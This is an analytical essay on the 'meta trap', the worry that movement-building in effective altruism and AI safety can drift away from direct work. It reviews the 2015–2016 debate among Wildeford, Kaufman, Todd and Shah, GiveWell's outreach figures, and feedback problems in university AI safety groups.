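# The meta trap: when movement-building loses touch with the work it is meant to support

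## What meta work is and how the worry about it arose

A movement is in the meta trap when it is good at expanding itself but not at achieving its purpose. The term comes from effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence and argument to try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. Peter Wildeford (2015), then writing as Peter Hurford, introduced the term in *EA risks falling into a "meta trap". But we can avoid it*. People have since raised the same worry about AI safety, the field concerned with preventing catastrophic harm from AI systems, where many organisations exist to recruit and train newcomers.

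### Object-level work and meta work

Object-level work, or direct work, is work on the problem itself. Meta work means helping other people do object-level work by recruiting, training or advising them, or by raising money for them.

The Against Malaria Foundation, which the *Timeline of effective altruism* dates to August 2004, pays for bednets that protect people from mosquitoes. Donating to it supports object-level work, while donating to Charity Science, a group that in 2015 raised money for charities of this sort, supports meta work. In AI safety, a researcher who looks for ways to detect deception in a language model does object-level work, while the staff of a programme that trains such researchers do meta work. People in AI safety usually call this field-building or capacity-building, which means meta work intended to increase the number, skill or coordination of people in the field.

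The case for meta work is that it can achieve more than spending the same money or time on direct work. If a dollar spent on fundraising brings a bednet charity several dollars it would not otherwise have received, a donor provides more nets by paying for fundraising than by paying for nets. Similarly, a researcher who spends a year bringing two equally able colleagues into the field, neither of whom would have joined without her, has probably added more research than she could have done herself in that year.

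Figures from the time show how attractive meta work looked. In *Why Global Poverty?* (2015), the text of a conference talk, the software developer Jeff Kaufman cited a very rough estimate of $2,300 for each life saved with bednets. Rohin Shah's *Thoughts on the "Meta Trap"* (2016) reports that Giving What We Can, which asks people to pledge part of their income to charity, claimed to raise an average of $104 for each dollar spent, or $6 on its pessimistic calculation. If the money raised does as much good as money for bednets, $2,300 given to Giving What We Can saves six lives on the pessimistic figure and more than a hundred on the average one, compared with one life if the donor buys nets.

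A multiplier, or leverage ratio, is the object-level value that a meta project claims to cause, divided by what the project spent. The calculation should include only counterfactual impact, which is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the project. It should therefore exclude a gift that the donor would have made anyway. Nobody can directly observe what would have happened without the project.

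A few organisations come up again and again in this debate:

- GiveWell researches charities, mostly in global health, and recommends the few where it thinks a donation does the most good.
- Giving What We Can recruits people to a giving pledge; the *EA Handbook* describes members who give 10% of their earnings to the most effective charities.
- 80,000 Hours, which takes its name from the number of hours in a career, researches which careers do the most good and advises people on choosing one.
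- The Centre for Effective Altruism runs the movement's conferences and supports its local groups.
- Coefficient Giving, which went by the name Open Philanthropy until 2025, is a large grantmaker and a major funder of AI safety work, field-building included.
- MATS runs a research fellowship in which newcomers to AI safety work for some months under an experienced mentor.
- BlueDot Impact teaches online courses on AI safety.
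- Kairos supports AI safety groups at universities and runs a part-time research programme with mentors.

### The argument of 2015 and 2016

The journalist Dylan Matthews put the worry into print in Vox's *I spent a weekend at Google talking with nerds about charity* (2015), after attending Effective Altruism Global, a conference at Google's campus in Mountain View, from 31 July to 2 August 2015. He admired the movement's work on poverty and factory farming. His main complaint was that the movement was very white, very male and full of tech workers, and that such people were persuading each other that computer science research was the best way to save the world. He also had a smaller complaint about meta-charity, which he wrote would, if taken too far, result in a movement "really good at expanding itself but not necessarily good at actually helping people". *The Meta Trap*, a later collection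 of posts on the Effective Altruism Forum, repeats that sentence almost word for word to define "meta trap".

The idea had already come up at the conference. Kaufman, who with his wife gave away half their income, had used his talk to compare global poverty with other causes, including movement growth. He favoured growth because more members meant more money for good projects and more thought about hard questions. But he rejected the plan of first growing the movement as large as possible and only then turning to helping people. In *Why Global Poverty?* he said flatly that nobody could convert an organisation built for growth in that way. He therefore thought the movement had to help people while it grew, and he tried to divide his own efforts equally between the two.

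Staff of the Centre for Effective Altruism replied to Matthews in *Effective altruism is a big tent*, but did not discuss meta-charity. They defended the interest in AI, disowned some attendees' remark that global poverty was a "rounding error", and agreed that the movement could be more diverse and less pleased with itself.

On 25 August, Wildeford set out five ways in which meta work can fail, including chains of steps that break and endless preparation for work that never starts. He accepted the multiplier argument, donated to meta charities and had even paid for a version of one of the long-winded recruitment schemes he warned about. He did not believe that effective altruism had fallen into the trap yet. He wanted people to scrutinise a plan harder the more steps lay between it and its final benefit, and he wanted more of them to keep a substantial stake in direct work. Like Kaufman,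 he was aiming for an even split, though he did not know whether 50% was the right number.

Readers took the post as a stronger attack than this. A month later Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours complained that he had seen people cite it several times as a reason not to give to meta charities. In *Why we need more meta*, Todd (2015) granted that the post's arguments were good but denied that they supported that conclusion. He wrote that everyone agreed a movement should not be all meta, and that the question was where the balance lay and whether it should change. He estimated that meta work took less than 5% of the movement's resources, so an even split would have meant a huge expansion of it. Todd worked for a meta organisation and had an obvious interest in the answer, but his point is fair, and Wildeford had already conceded it to a commenter on his own post. Wildeford said his advice was for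 readers of the forum, who in his experience favoured meta organisations much more than donors at large did.

Shah added to the list of traps on 20 December 2016. He too did meta work. Most of his work was coordinating local effective altruism groups, and he thought that most meta charities deserved more money than they had. He feared that donors impressed by leverage ratios might in future give them more than they were worth. In the discussion that followed, a donor said they had found nothing new in the post. Shah replied that the case for meta work was easy to find, since every meta organisation made it when asking for donations, whereas he had taken about a year to assemble the considerations on the other side. The donor answered that the general arguments for meta work were intuitive but not easy to find.

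Kaufman, Wildeford and Shah all wanted meta work to continue, and two of them gave it half of their money or effort. They disagreed with Todd about the right proportion of meta work and about the future, and a surprising amount of the disagreement was over terminology.

### What counts as meta

Wildeford first defined meta work narrowly, as work on getting more people to work on a cause. In a comment on the post, Eric Herboso pointed out that people also used the term for research into which interventions are best, which he did not think posed the same danger. He would rather have seen more money go to research than to animal charities themselves, because most kinds of animal welfare intervention had not been evaluated at all and even the recommended ones came with serious caveats. Wildeford agreed, replying that research into priorities was technically meta but that it was probably right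 to treat it as object-level, because fewer of the traps applied to it. He also counted the Against Malaria Foundation as object-level, though it is strictly a meta organisation because it works through partners on the ground.

Todd used the word more broadly. He counted both research into priorities and the marketing of particular causes as meta, and together these made up the vast majority of meta work in 2015. He distinguished them from "second-level meta", which promotes effective altruism in general in the hope that good projects will follow. First-level meta promotes a particular cause, charity or career. A campaign to raise money for bednets is first-level, and a conference to introduce students to effective altruism is second-level. Todd could name only one full-time organisation doing second-level meta, besides some volunteers and a few projects such as a book. He concluded that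 Wildeford was really worried about second-level meta, and that the movement had even less of it than the overall figures for meta work suggested.

This reading of Wildeford is right about research but too neat about marketing. The first examples of meta charities in Wildeford's post are groups that raise money for the Against Malaria Foundation, which is first-level work by Todd's definition. Wildeford was worried about distance, the number of steps between a plan and its benefit. Distance and generality often go together, but not always. For example, someone who trains the trainers of bednet fundraisers is several steps from any net but still promotes a single charity.

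The Center for Applied Rationality was harder to classify. It ran workshops to improve people's reasoning, and Stefan Schubert asked why it would count as meta in Wildeford's sense when it did not work on movement growth. Wildeford still counted it and thought it was at risk of falling into the trap. Another participant, Evan, proposed splitting meta work into seven categories and placed the Center in four of them. Schubert agreed that a single category was too coarse but warned that too many would be hard to remember, and he suggested movement growth, support for existing members, prioritisation and research. In the discussion of Todd's reply, one commenter suggested that better decision-making might be a separate cause. Another noted that around half of the Center's revenue came from workshops, which looked more like customers buying a service than like altruism.

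Schubert also argued that most people had object-level jobs such as growing food before the Scientific Revolution, and that most people now work on improving how others do such things. He meant this as a defence of meta work, since the change came with enormous progress. But it also shows that the definition can be too broad. If improving other people's work is enough to make a job meta, then an agricultural engineer has a meta job, which is not the kind of job people were worried about in 2015.

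Shah drew the line differently again. He limited himself to work that promotes effective altruism in the abstract or raises funds for effective charities, so he included 80,000 Hours and the Center for Applied Rationality and left out GiveWell. Todd found this odd. He wrote that GiveWell researches which charities are most effective and publicises the results, and 80,000 Hours does the same for careers, so either both are meta or neither is. Shah replied that he had deliberately left out first-level work like GiveWell's because he was interested in the activities that the traps affect. Among first-level work, he thought these were mainly fundraising, especially from people already in the movement. That is a sensible way to choose a target, but it does not fully answer Todd's comparison, because 80,000 Hours also did plenty of research.

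These choices change the totals a good deal. One commenter on Todd's reply added up meta budgets of about $4.2 million, of which GiveWell accounted for $2.1 million and the Center for Applied Rationality for $0.8 million. Without those two, less than a third of the total remains. People who disagree about whether there is too much or too little meta work may therefore be counting different organisations, and a percentage is hard to interpret without knowing which ones it includes.

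The distinction between meta and direct work is harder to apply in AI safety. The same commenter hesitated over how to classify organisations working on existential risks (threats to humanity's survival or long-term prospects). They did a lot of priorities research and marketing, which sounded like meta work, but there were no object-level organisations beneath them for that work to support, so he counted them as direct. Todd's two levels are also hard to apply. Relative to effective altruism as a whole, a course on AI safety is first-level because it promotes one cause. Within AI safety, however, a group that draws students into the field without specifying what they will do there has the looseness Todd associated with the second level. People who argue about too much field-building in AI safety often mean this general kind, more than a fellowship that places someone with a particular researcher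 on a particular project.

In his reply to Shah, Todd asked for a detailed case that the traps were real problems, rather than a list of things that might go wrong. A commenter on Wildeford's post had made a similar request a year earlier, asking how many people worked on each side and whether more work on growth had actually produced more growth. The material for an answer varies widely. Economists and philosophers have built formal models of how much a movement should spend on growth, and historians and sociologists have studied organisations that came to serve their own survival. There are also counts of money and people, meta organisations' published evaluations of their own impact, surveys of what drew people in, reports on hiring, records of what research fellows went on to do, and the judgement of funders and researchers who see the results first-hand.

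## The 2015 argument: five ways meta work can fail

Wildeford's five traps vary in strength. Anyone can check some of them with simple arithmetic. Another is a factual claim about what attracts people to a movement, and GiveWell's later experience provides direct evidence about it.

### A long chain may achieve nothing

Wildeford began with an experiment by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. They described a woman called Linda, who had studied philosophy and cared about social justice, and asked whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. Most people chose the second, which cannot be more likely because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. Wildeford thought that supporters of meta charities were prone to this mistake, known as the conjunction fallacy, because their plans have many steps and work only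 if every step does.

His example was a plan to pay someone to find volunteer mentors for new effective altruism groups at universities. The groups would recruit students, who would graduate, take well-paid jobs and donate to the charities GiveWell recommends. By his count, the salary was five steps away from any benefit. The employee might be bad at finding mentors, or the mentors might advise the groups no better than the employee could have. A group might never get going for reasons unrelated to mentoring, or it might persuade hardly anyone to donate.

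Suppose each of the five steps has a 70% chance of working, given that the earlier ones have worked. The chance that all five work is 0.7⁵, or about 17%. Someone who looks at the steps one at a time will find each likely to work and may not notice that the whole plan will probably fail.

However, a plan that will probably fail can still be a good use of money. Suppose each step doubles the money's value when it works, so that a dollar becomes $32 of donations if every step succeeds. A 17% chance of $32 is worth about $5.40 on average, compared with $1 from giving directly. If a step works with probability *p* and multiplies the value by *m* when it does, the expected return on a dollar is the product of *p* × *m* over all the steps, so adding a step improves the plan whenever its *p* × *m* is above 1. For a step with a 70% chance of working, a multiplier of 1.43 is enough. The conjunction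 fallacy therefore gives a risk-neutral donor, who cares only about the average result, no reason to refuse the plan. Wildeford accepted that the plan might have a high expected value, but he worried that as people added steps, the extra risk would outgrow the extra leverage.

This can happen only if people overestimate the chances or particularly dislike achieving nothing. Overestimation is the more serious problem, because errors multiply along the chain. If the true chance at each step is 50% rather than 70%, the chance that all five work falls to 3% and the expected return falls from $5.40 to $1, no better than direct giving. The same error in a one-step plan lowers the return only from $1.40 to $1. Shah made this point without numbers, writing that if most organisations along a chain overestimate their impact, the one at the top will vastly overestimate its own. He added that the people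 who start meta organisations are likely to be those who already think well of them. A short chain with a high multiplier leaves far more room for error. *GWWC's 2025 impact evaluation (executive summary)* claims that Giving What We Can caused $7 in donations for each dollar it spent, and the true return could be several times lower and still exceed $1.

Shah also examined a real case similar to Wildeford's example. An effort to start local groups was estimated to have produced between $187 and $1,270 of value per hour of staff time. Shah pointed out that this left out the time of the people who started the groups, which he put at about 20 hours per group. Including it lowered the range to between $167 and $890. He also suspected that even the pessimistic estimate assumed too few groups had gone silent, and he settled on about $200 an hour. Someone from 80,000 Hours replied that the organisers'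 time might displace little other work, because much of it came out of leisure. Shah strongly disagreed, and a student who ran the group at Berkeley said that the ten hours a week it took would otherwise have gone to another class, a paid teaching job or research. Shah's $200 was a judgement, made without follow-up data on the groups. If he was right, the project produced value, but less than a sixth of the original $1,270 estimate. He still thought it had been worthwhile.

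A donor has less reason to avoid the risk of achieving nothing than someone investing their own savings does. People who need bednets lose little if one donor's plan fails, provided that other donors' plans succeed. But this argument holds only if the plans fail independently. If many of them depend on students continuing to donate after graduation, those plans will all fail together if the students stop.

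Shah replied that a meta organisation usually helps many organisations below it, and it is very unlikely that all of them achieve nothing. This is correct, but it applies only to the later links. Suppose that the employee in Wildeford's plan supports ten groups. The first two links, finding good mentors and having them be of use, are common to all ten, while the other three can hold for one group and fail for another. With 70% at every link as before, the chance that at least one group gets as far as donations is about 48%, compared with 17% for a single group. Adding more groups would barely help, because the two shared links both hold only 49% of the time. Shah described the remaining risk as the meta organisation itself not adding enough to justify its cost.

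The trap is therefore real for donors who trust their estimates too much, and it gets worse with each step in the chain, but it is not a reason to reject all long chains.

### Club Club

In college, Wildeford used to joke about a "Club Club" whose meetings would be about advertising Club Club and recruiting and keeping members. On his grumpier days he worried that effective altruism might become like this, and he returned to the university groups to show how. If the groups stopped encouraging students to donate to GiveWell's charities and instead told them that starting more groups was the most valuable thing they could do, the groups would only produce more groups, and nobody would get a bednet as a result.

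Shah was not worried. He argued that a chain of impact, the series of steps by which a meta project is supposed to lead to object-level results, always ends in object-level work. A meta organisation helps an object-level organisation either directly or through one or more other meta organisations. The team at the Centre for Effective Altruism that supported local groups, one of the most meta teams he could think of, could count large groups. The groups could count pledges and career changes, Giving What We Can could put a value on a pledge, and the charities that received the money had their own measures. For the chain to fail, one of the organisations would have to change direction drastically.

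This is a good reply to the joke, but it shows only that each organisation has some connection to direct work, not that the movement as a whole does a reasonable amount of it. Imagine a movement of 50 direct workers and 50 recruiters that gains 100 people a year. Of the newcomers, 20 go into direct work in the first year, 10 in the second and 5 in the third, and the rest become recruiters. After three years, 85 of the movement's 400 members do direct work, so the share has fallen from half to about a fifth. In the third year 220 recruiters worked to add five direct workers, yet every organisation employing them could truthfully describe a chain that ended in direct work. Shah allowed that the object-level impact at the end of a chain might be much smaller than people expected. He treated this as part of the problem of chains that fail, but we would also see it in a movement absorbed in its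 own growth.

A commenter on Wildeford's post thought that donors would prevent this. People gave to Charity Science because it demonstrably moved money to good charities, and they would have no reason to give if it stopped. Another participant pointed out that Charity Science was unusual because it designed its fundraising experiments so that success or failure would be easy to see. The first commenter conceded that the argument covered only donors who insist on such evidence, and that there might be fewer of them than first assumed. Wildeford added that the check from donors gets weaker as projects move two or more levels away from direct work.

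People might also drift towards recruiting because it is easier to start than direct work. One commenter wrote that Harvard's effective altruism group had sometimes struggled to find anything to do besides organising talks and outreach events, because direct work is hard. Under Shah's post, another commenter suggested that this also affects careers. Few people can do direct work part-time, whereas anyone can persuade a relative to give to a better charity, and the first few attempts may do a lot of good. When these people look for a full-time job, their experience is in meta work, but they have already used up the easy opportunities. Neither commenter had data, but both accounts suggest how a movement could end up mostly recruiting even if its members still cared about helping people.

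When a reader asked what the signs of a meta trap would be, Wildeford proposed comparing the money that goes to meta work with the money that goes to object-level work. He also proposed measuring the average number of levels between meta projects and their results, weighted by funding. Both measures rightly cover the whole movement, because an organisation's account of its own chain cannot show whether the movement is in a meta trap.

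### Putting off the choice between causes

People in effective altruism disagree about whether global poverty, animal welfare or threats to humanity's survival matters most. Wildeford complained that meta work had joined this list as a cause of its own, though it exists to make the others go better. He thought too many people, himself included, gave to meta charities as a pleasant way to support the movement in general without doing the hard work of deciding which cause was best. The movement then missed out on the discussion and learning those decisions would have brought. He made an exception for donors who fund research into which cause is best, or who hope to recruit people who will help answer that question.

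A commenter on Shah's post took almost the opposite view, arguing that meta work is a sensible choice for someone who does not know which cause is best, because the people and money it produces can go to any of several causes. The commenter thought people are generally overconfident, and worried more that they would settle on a cause too firmly than that they would hesitate for too long.

This defence depends on somebody eventually making a better decision, since flexibility has no other benefit. Suppose one cause does ten units of good per dollar and another does one, and a donor cannot tell which is which. If she gives to either today, she does 5.5 units per dollar on average. If she pays to recruit people who find out which cause is better before they give, each dollar they bring does ten units. But if the recruits are as undecided as she is and pick at random, or pass the question on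 to recruits of their own, each dollar does 5.5 units again. Wildeford's exception therefore covers more or less the only case in which the defence succeeds.

The defence also does not apply to much of what people call meta work. Giving to a group that raises money for bednets, for example, is still a bet on bednets. And a donor who only wants to keep her options open can simply save the money. One reader of Wildeford's post, who admitted to the same habit, decided to put the money into a fund and give it away after choosing a cause. Meta work is the better choice for an undecided donor only if it does more good than saving the money.

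Wildeford was right that a donor needs a view about causes to judge a meta charity, because a recruit's value depends on what the recruit goes on to do. The meta trap is a valid criticism of donors who avoid the question, but it does not show that their money is wasted. Shah agreed that the problem was important, but his only suggestion was to make people aware of it.

### Sharpening the axe

Wildeford repeated a saying often attributed to Abraham Lincoln, about a man who has six hours to chop down a tree and spends the first four sharpening his axe. He thought this was generally good advice, but a man who sharpens for all six hours has made a mistake. A movement is in a harder position because it doesn't know how much time it has.

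Schubert replied that a movement obviously has to stop working on growth at some point, but that what mattered was how to divide effort now. He gave a lot of weight to the "haste consideration", the argument that early recruits are worth most because they have longer to work and to recruit others. Wildeford gave it little weight because he thought the traps undermined it. Shah left endless preparation off his own list of worries. He saw it as just a consequence of the other traps, since people who overestimate the value of meta work will do too much of it.

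Shah's explanation seems incomplete, because a movement could value growth correctly every year and still never start direct work. If a year of recruiting increases its numbers by 20%, it can do more good by waiting another year, and the same will be true next year. Something outside this yearly comparison has to end the waiting, such as a deadline or falling returns to recruitment. Mathematical models of growth are meant to estimate when that should happen.

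Kaufman doubted that a movement built for growth could switch to helping, even if it picked the right moment. He gave no argument for this in *Why Global Poverty?*, but one is easy to supply. A commenter called Howie on Shah's post asked whether an effective altruism community ten years in the future would prefer to be made up of people with ten years' experience of meta work, or of a biologist, a computer scientist, a lawyer and so on. Graduate degrees and professional networks take years to build, and often require object-level work along the way. A movement that had spent ten years on recruitment would be good at recruitment, and its leaders would be people who had succeeded at it.

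This makes Kaufman's claim plausible, but he gave no examples, so his phrase "not going to work" is too strong. His solution also requires less sacrifice than the image of the axe suggests. A movement of thousands, unlike a single woodcutter, can have some people sharpening while others chop, and the ones doing direct work build the expertise that the others will need later.

The discussion under Todd's reply turned to whether any organisation had decided in advance when to stop growing. One commenter noticed that the Centre for Effective Altruism was advertising 13 jobs and that GiveWell had gone from 18 full-time staff in March to 30 by September. Another said this was what worried people about a meta trap, because organisations kept adding jobs without first setting credible limits. The answer for GiveWell was that it aimed to keep its budget at 10% of the money it directed to charities.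 This rule restrains growth, because the organisation can spend more on staff only if it directs about ten times as much extra money to charities. The answers for the Centre were weaker. It expected to fill only six or seven of the 13 posts, and each of its projects thought carefully about what one more person would do.

### Good work as the best recruiter

Wildeford's last trap is that a movement may grow faster by doing its object-level work well than by promoting itself. "People aren't attracted to marketing", he wrote, but to people doing a good job. His evidence was GiveWell, which had concentrated on research and spent little on outreach but attracted many donors, including a large foundation.

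He was relying on GiveWell's *Our work on outreach* (2014). GiveWell had tried giving talks, meeting potential donors, approaching journalists and cold-calling foundations, and had concluded that active marketing contributed little to its growth. In December 2007, when a *New York Times* article about GiveWell was among the paper's most emailed, its website had about 50,000 visitors and it moved about $30,000 to charities. In December 2013 it had fewer than three times as many visitors but moved more than $4.3 million, not counting money from Good Ventures, a large foundation. Between those dates, GiveWell's research had become much more extensive and its donors had had years to check it.

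GiveWell also knew how 84 of its largest individual donors had found it. Twenty-two had been actively looking for advice on where to give, and they accounted for $4.9 million of the $11.4 million that the group had given over three years. Two had come through talks and two through networking. These figures support Wildeford less than they first seem to, because 21 donors, who gave $2.2 million, had come through Peter Singer, a philosopher who has spent decades persuading people to give more to the poor. His book *The Life You Can Save* recommended GiveWell, and Cari Tuna, the president of Good Ventures, had also read about GiveWell there. GiveWell did not have to do much marketing of its own partly because Singer was doing it, and a book that persuades people to give to effective charities is meta work by Wildeford's definition.

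Wildeford doubted part of this account when it came out. In a comment under GiveWell's post, he calculated that its talks had brought in $400 to $1,600 a year for each hour spent on them, which he called very impressive, and asked why GiveWell found talks disappointing. A staff member replied that a couple of talks accounted for most of the money and that those donors might have turned up anyway. The main objection was that the talks took up the founders' time, which they could have spent on research. That is a reason for GiveWell's founders not to give talks, but it isn't evidence that talks don't work.

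Replies to the 2015 post raised two further problems. One commenter objected that GiveWell was an odd example of object-level work, since it was clearly a meta organisation. The commenter suggested the creation of the Against Malaria Foundation instead, which had given the movement a clear success to rally around, and Wildeford agreed that this was a much better example. Schubert found the trap the most interesting of the five but thought that its effect would quickly run out. In his view, examples of direct work help with recruiting because people naturally prefer it to complicated indirect schemes, but a movement needs only a few of them.

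GiveWell's later history favours Schubert. In *Outreach Update for Board*, Arjmand and Hassenfeld (2022) told GiveWell's directors that the money it moved, excluding its largest funder, had stayed flat from 2015 to 2017. GiveWell's *Update on our work on outreach* (2017) described its research over the same period as better than ever. If good work were enough to bring growth, the money moved should have grown in those years. GiveWell decided that it now needed donations more than it needed better research, and expected its recommended charities to have over $200 million in unfilled needs. It made outreach a major priority.

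In early 2017 GiveWell spent about $20,000 on podcast advertisements, and by November it had traced about $8,000 in donations to them. It valued the new donors at $20,000 to $45,000 over five years, including repeat gifts. Late in the year it spent about $100,000 more and within two months traced $89,551 in donations, from donors it valued at $250,000 to $410,000 over five years. These are GiveWell's own estimates and depend on how many donors keep giving, but by those figures the marketing at least paid for itself.

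It is less clear that outreach caused the much larger growth that followed. Donations rose significantly in 2018, although GiveWell did not hire its first head of growth until that June. Between 2020 and 2021, donations through GiveWell from donors other than Open Philanthropy rose by $104 million. Arjmand and Hassenfeld could trace roughly $10 million of the rise to particular outreach activities, and one gift from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, accounted for $53 million. An experiment with direct mail cost $190,000 and brought in about $40,000. Arjmand and Hassenfeld thought most of the growth came organically from GiveWell's reputation and growing public interest in giving effectively.

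However, some of this "organic" growth, which GiveWell did not have to pay for, came from other people's meta work. When GiveWell asked these donors how they had found it, many described reading Singer's book or *Doing Good Better*, by the philosopher William MacAskill. Todd had counted MacAskill's book as second-level meta, or general promotion of the movement.

More recent figures fit Wildeford's view better. According to GiveWell's *Metrics Report 2025*, it raised $616 million that year, 49% more than the year before, mainly because returning donors gave 77% more. These donors presumably like GiveWell's work, though GiveWell also employs people to look after them. A weaker version of Wildeford's claim holds. Good work keeps supporters and gives promoters something worth promoting, but GiveWell still needed other people to spread the word, and for a few years that was not enough.

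### Wildeford's remedies

Wildeford proposed two precautions for a movement that, in his view, was not yet in the trap.

The first was extra scrutiny for plans that are many steps from their benefit. Donors should ask whether each step adds impact or just another way to fail, which amounts to asking whether *p* × *m* is above 1. Donors can also use this arithmetic to estimate roughly how much more scrutiny a longer plan needs. A donor who suspects that people overestimate the return at every step by 20% should want a one-step plan to promise at least $1.20 for each dollar, and a five-step plan to promise about $2.50. Shah endorsed the rule and praised 80,000 Hours for publishing details of some of the career changes it had caused, which let outsiders see what its totals were based on. Another commenter suggested that meta projects publish low, average and ambitious targets for the coming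 year, with their confidence in each. Wildeford liked this too. Comparing results with those targets would directly test for overestimation, the main problem in a long chain.

His second precaution was to have a personal stake in object-level results, so he gave half of his donations to GiveWell's recommended charities. A commenter who did meta work full-time agreed, but said this made it harder to hire people and buy food.

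Todd thought this was the wrong way for an individual to decide. He guessed that the movement should spend 10–20% of its resources on meta work, and thought individuals should try to move the total towards that share rather than copy it in their own giving. Since he believed the actual share was much lower, he thought a donor who agreed with him should give mostly to meta charities, but still keep around 25% for object-level work, both to learn and to send a signal to others. If the aim is only to correct the movement's overall balance, Todd's approach is better than an even split. But Wildeford wanted donors to keep paying attention to whether anyone was actually being helped, and giving 25% to object-level work isn't much worse for that purpose than giving 50%.

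## Whether meta work gets worse feedback than direct work

Wildeford wanted donors to keep checking whether meta work was helping anybody. How well they can check depends on feedback, and two commenters on Shah's post suspected that meta work gets worse feedback than direct work. One of them called full-time meta work the most difficult kind of work for this reason. The commenter also thought it was the easiest kind to do harm with, because it can damage the whole movement's reputation.

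A feedback loop is the route by which information about results reaches the people who make decisions and changes what they do. Feedback is useful if it meets four conditions:

- It comes soon enough to act on.
- It tracks the real goal, and not just something that usually goes along with the goal.
- It reaches whoever decides what to do next.
- It changes what they fund or do.

A baker's feedback meets all four conditions. She knows by the evening how much bread she has sold, and people buy it because they want it. She decides what to bake tomorrow, and if she ignores her customers she will go out of business. Charities of every kind get worse feedback, because donors pay and other people benefit.

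### A university group

Student groups are a useful test because several have published frank accounts of their results. *Lessons learned from starting an AI safety university group* describes a group at the University of British Columbia. In its first academic year, about 50 people took part in its programmes, more than 150 joined its online chat, and its three social events each drew 30 to 50 people or more. Organisers can see numbers like these within weeks. The founders also wanted at least four people to be working on AI safety because of the group within two years, and at least 15 to take the idea more seriously. They exceeded their expectations on almost every metric, but admitted that their poorly specified goals made success hard to measure.

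Career outcomes take longer to appear. In the discussion of *Lessons from a year of university AI safety field building*, an organiser from the University of Chicago's group estimated that a very junior student needs at least three years to reach an organisation that does good research, though early research experience might save about one year. An organiser who waited to see those outcomes before changing a programme would run it at least three times unchanged.

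Others have seen people move faster. Asya Bergal, who works on field-building grants at Coefficient Giving, argued for much more of this work in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026). When a reader asked whether there was still time for it before very powerful AI arrives, someone replied that many people, including some university students, do useful work within a year of getting involved. Both estimates can be right, since "useful work" is a lower bar than a job at a good research organisation, and the quickest students are not typical.

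People may never find out whether the resulting research made a catastrophe less likely. If no catastrophe happens, the research may have prevented one, or there may never have been any danger.

Even knowing participants' careers may not show whether a group has met its goal. The British Columbia organisers wanted four people to work in AI safety because of the group. Josh, one of the organisers, knew of about seven former participants who now did, but he could only guess that the group had played a part in some of their decisions, so the organisers could not tell whether they had met their goal. Attendance had exceeded their expectations, but fewer members had gone on to careers in AI safety than Josh had expected given the interest in the group.

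Attendance figures also don't show when a group puts people off. Bergal lists alienating potential supporters as one way field-building can do harm. Someone who comes to one meeting, decides that AI safety is silly and never returns still counts as an attendee, and she is unlikely to tell the organisers why she left.

The people running a group may have left by the time they could learn from its members' careers. Gabriel Wu, who now works on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) at OpenAI, told Bergal that students in Harvard's AI safety group had noticed him and pushed him to apply for things. He became the group's director after others graduated. The students who had encouraged him were no longer running the group by the time he had a career they could learn from.

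Information can also get lost between people running a group at the same time. Khire, yix and colleagues warn in *Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative Retrospective 2025-2026* that the organisers of many groups know little about each other's interests and plans, and that this may weaken feedback. The leaders of their own group hold about four one-to-one conversations a week with newcomers, partly to find out how each person thinks about AI safety. At least 15 of the group's members got AI safety roles that year. The retrospective calls it an outlier year, and one good year cannot show that the conversations were the reason. But a conversation can reveal, while there is still time to help her, that a student is about to take a job in finance because she thinks she isn't good enough for research.

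The last condition, that feedback changes what people do, depends largely on funders. A student group's members do not pay for it, so a group that helps nobody can carry on for as long as it has volunteers and grants. Coefficient Giving looks for evidence about its grants, and it surveyed people in or near the field in 2020 and 2023 partly for this purpose. However, the 2023 survey mostly captured the effects of programmes from 2020 to 2022, and Bergal warns against treating it as up to date. The feedback therefore reaches the funder after one to three years, and it covers what influenced people's careers rather than what those careers achieved.

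### How a chain of metrics can go wrong

When people can't observe the real goal in time, they use a proxy metric, a countable stand-in for it. Shah pointed out that every organisation in a long chain of impact has its own proxy, and that each can do well on its proxy while the next link gets weaker.

His example was the chain from the Centre for Effective Altruism's local groups team down to bednets. If the team counts large groups, a group might become "large" by holding big speaker events and counting vaguely interested students as members. The groups count pledges to give, so they might attract students with free food and then press them to sign, and more of those students would soon drop out. Giving What We Can counts pledges, money pledged and money already donated. It might build its community around members who already earn a living, because they donate sooner. Students left out of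 that community might forget their pledges before they had any income, but the organisation would still include them in its totals. Even the Against Malaria Foundation might choose places where nets are cheap to distribute over places with much more malaria, to lower its cost per net.

Every count a group keeps can rise while its results get worse. Suppose ten groups each persuade five students to pledge, and 80% of those students later donate, which makes 40 donors. The groups then start offering free food. Each now gets ten pledges, but only 30% of the students later donate. Pledges have doubled from 50 to 100, but donors have fallen from 40 to 30. The organisers see the extra pledges within weeks, but nobody can count the donors until the students have graduated and found jobs.

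Shah wrote that he did not think his stories were true, though he could believe weaker versions. He worried in particular that pledges from local groups were worth less than the average pledge. He also thought that bad metrics did more damage the further an organisation was from direct work. If the Against Malaria Foundation focuses too much on its cost per net, it still protects people from malaria, but if every metric in the chain is misleading, the team at the top may achieve very little.

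Todd asked for evidence that the traps were real, and added that organisations discussed their metrics in depth in their impact evaluations. Shah had little evidence. He thought local groups sometimes sacrificed the quality of pledges for quantity. Students at Berkeley who pledged had almost no contact with Giving What We Can's community, though he did not know whether this was normal, and many students told him they would pledge and then did not. He said he could not give more evidence because outsiders can see only an organisation's metrics, which look the same whether it is doing good or has just become skilled at raising them. When he reviewed the post in 2021, he agreed that its biggest weakness was that it did not show that any of the traps had occurred.

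Todd's request was fair, and Shah never fully met it. But an outsider's lack of evidence does not show that the metrics are sound. Giving What We Can could compare how long students from local groups keep donating with how long its other members do, but Shah did not have the records to do so. Donors can reasonably ask the organisations that hold the data to settle the question.

The same question arises about growth in AI safety. Kairos chose to build programmes that cost little for each extra participant. Its programme for people who organise university groups went from 15 organisers a semester to more than 100, and its research mentorship programme grew fivefold. This growth is good news if later participants gain about as much as earlier ones did. Enrolment figures arrive quickly but don't show whether this is so. To find out, Kairos would need to track what participants and the members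 of their groups went on to do.

### What a movement learns by doing the work

Howie, the commenter who asked what skills the movement would want in ten years, made two arguments for direct work that do not depend on anyone misusing a metric.

He argued that object-level work may teach a movement more than meta work, because it might have better feedback loops and put people in touch with specialists. Knowing one subject in detail may also be the best way to get better at understanding the world. He compared this with liberal arts colleges' claim that students should specialise in something even if the purpose of their education is to learn critical thinking. Another commenter agreed, and said that effective altruism sometimes resembled a company running a big marketing campaign while still developing its product. This commenter admitted to being less satisfied with the product than most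 people.

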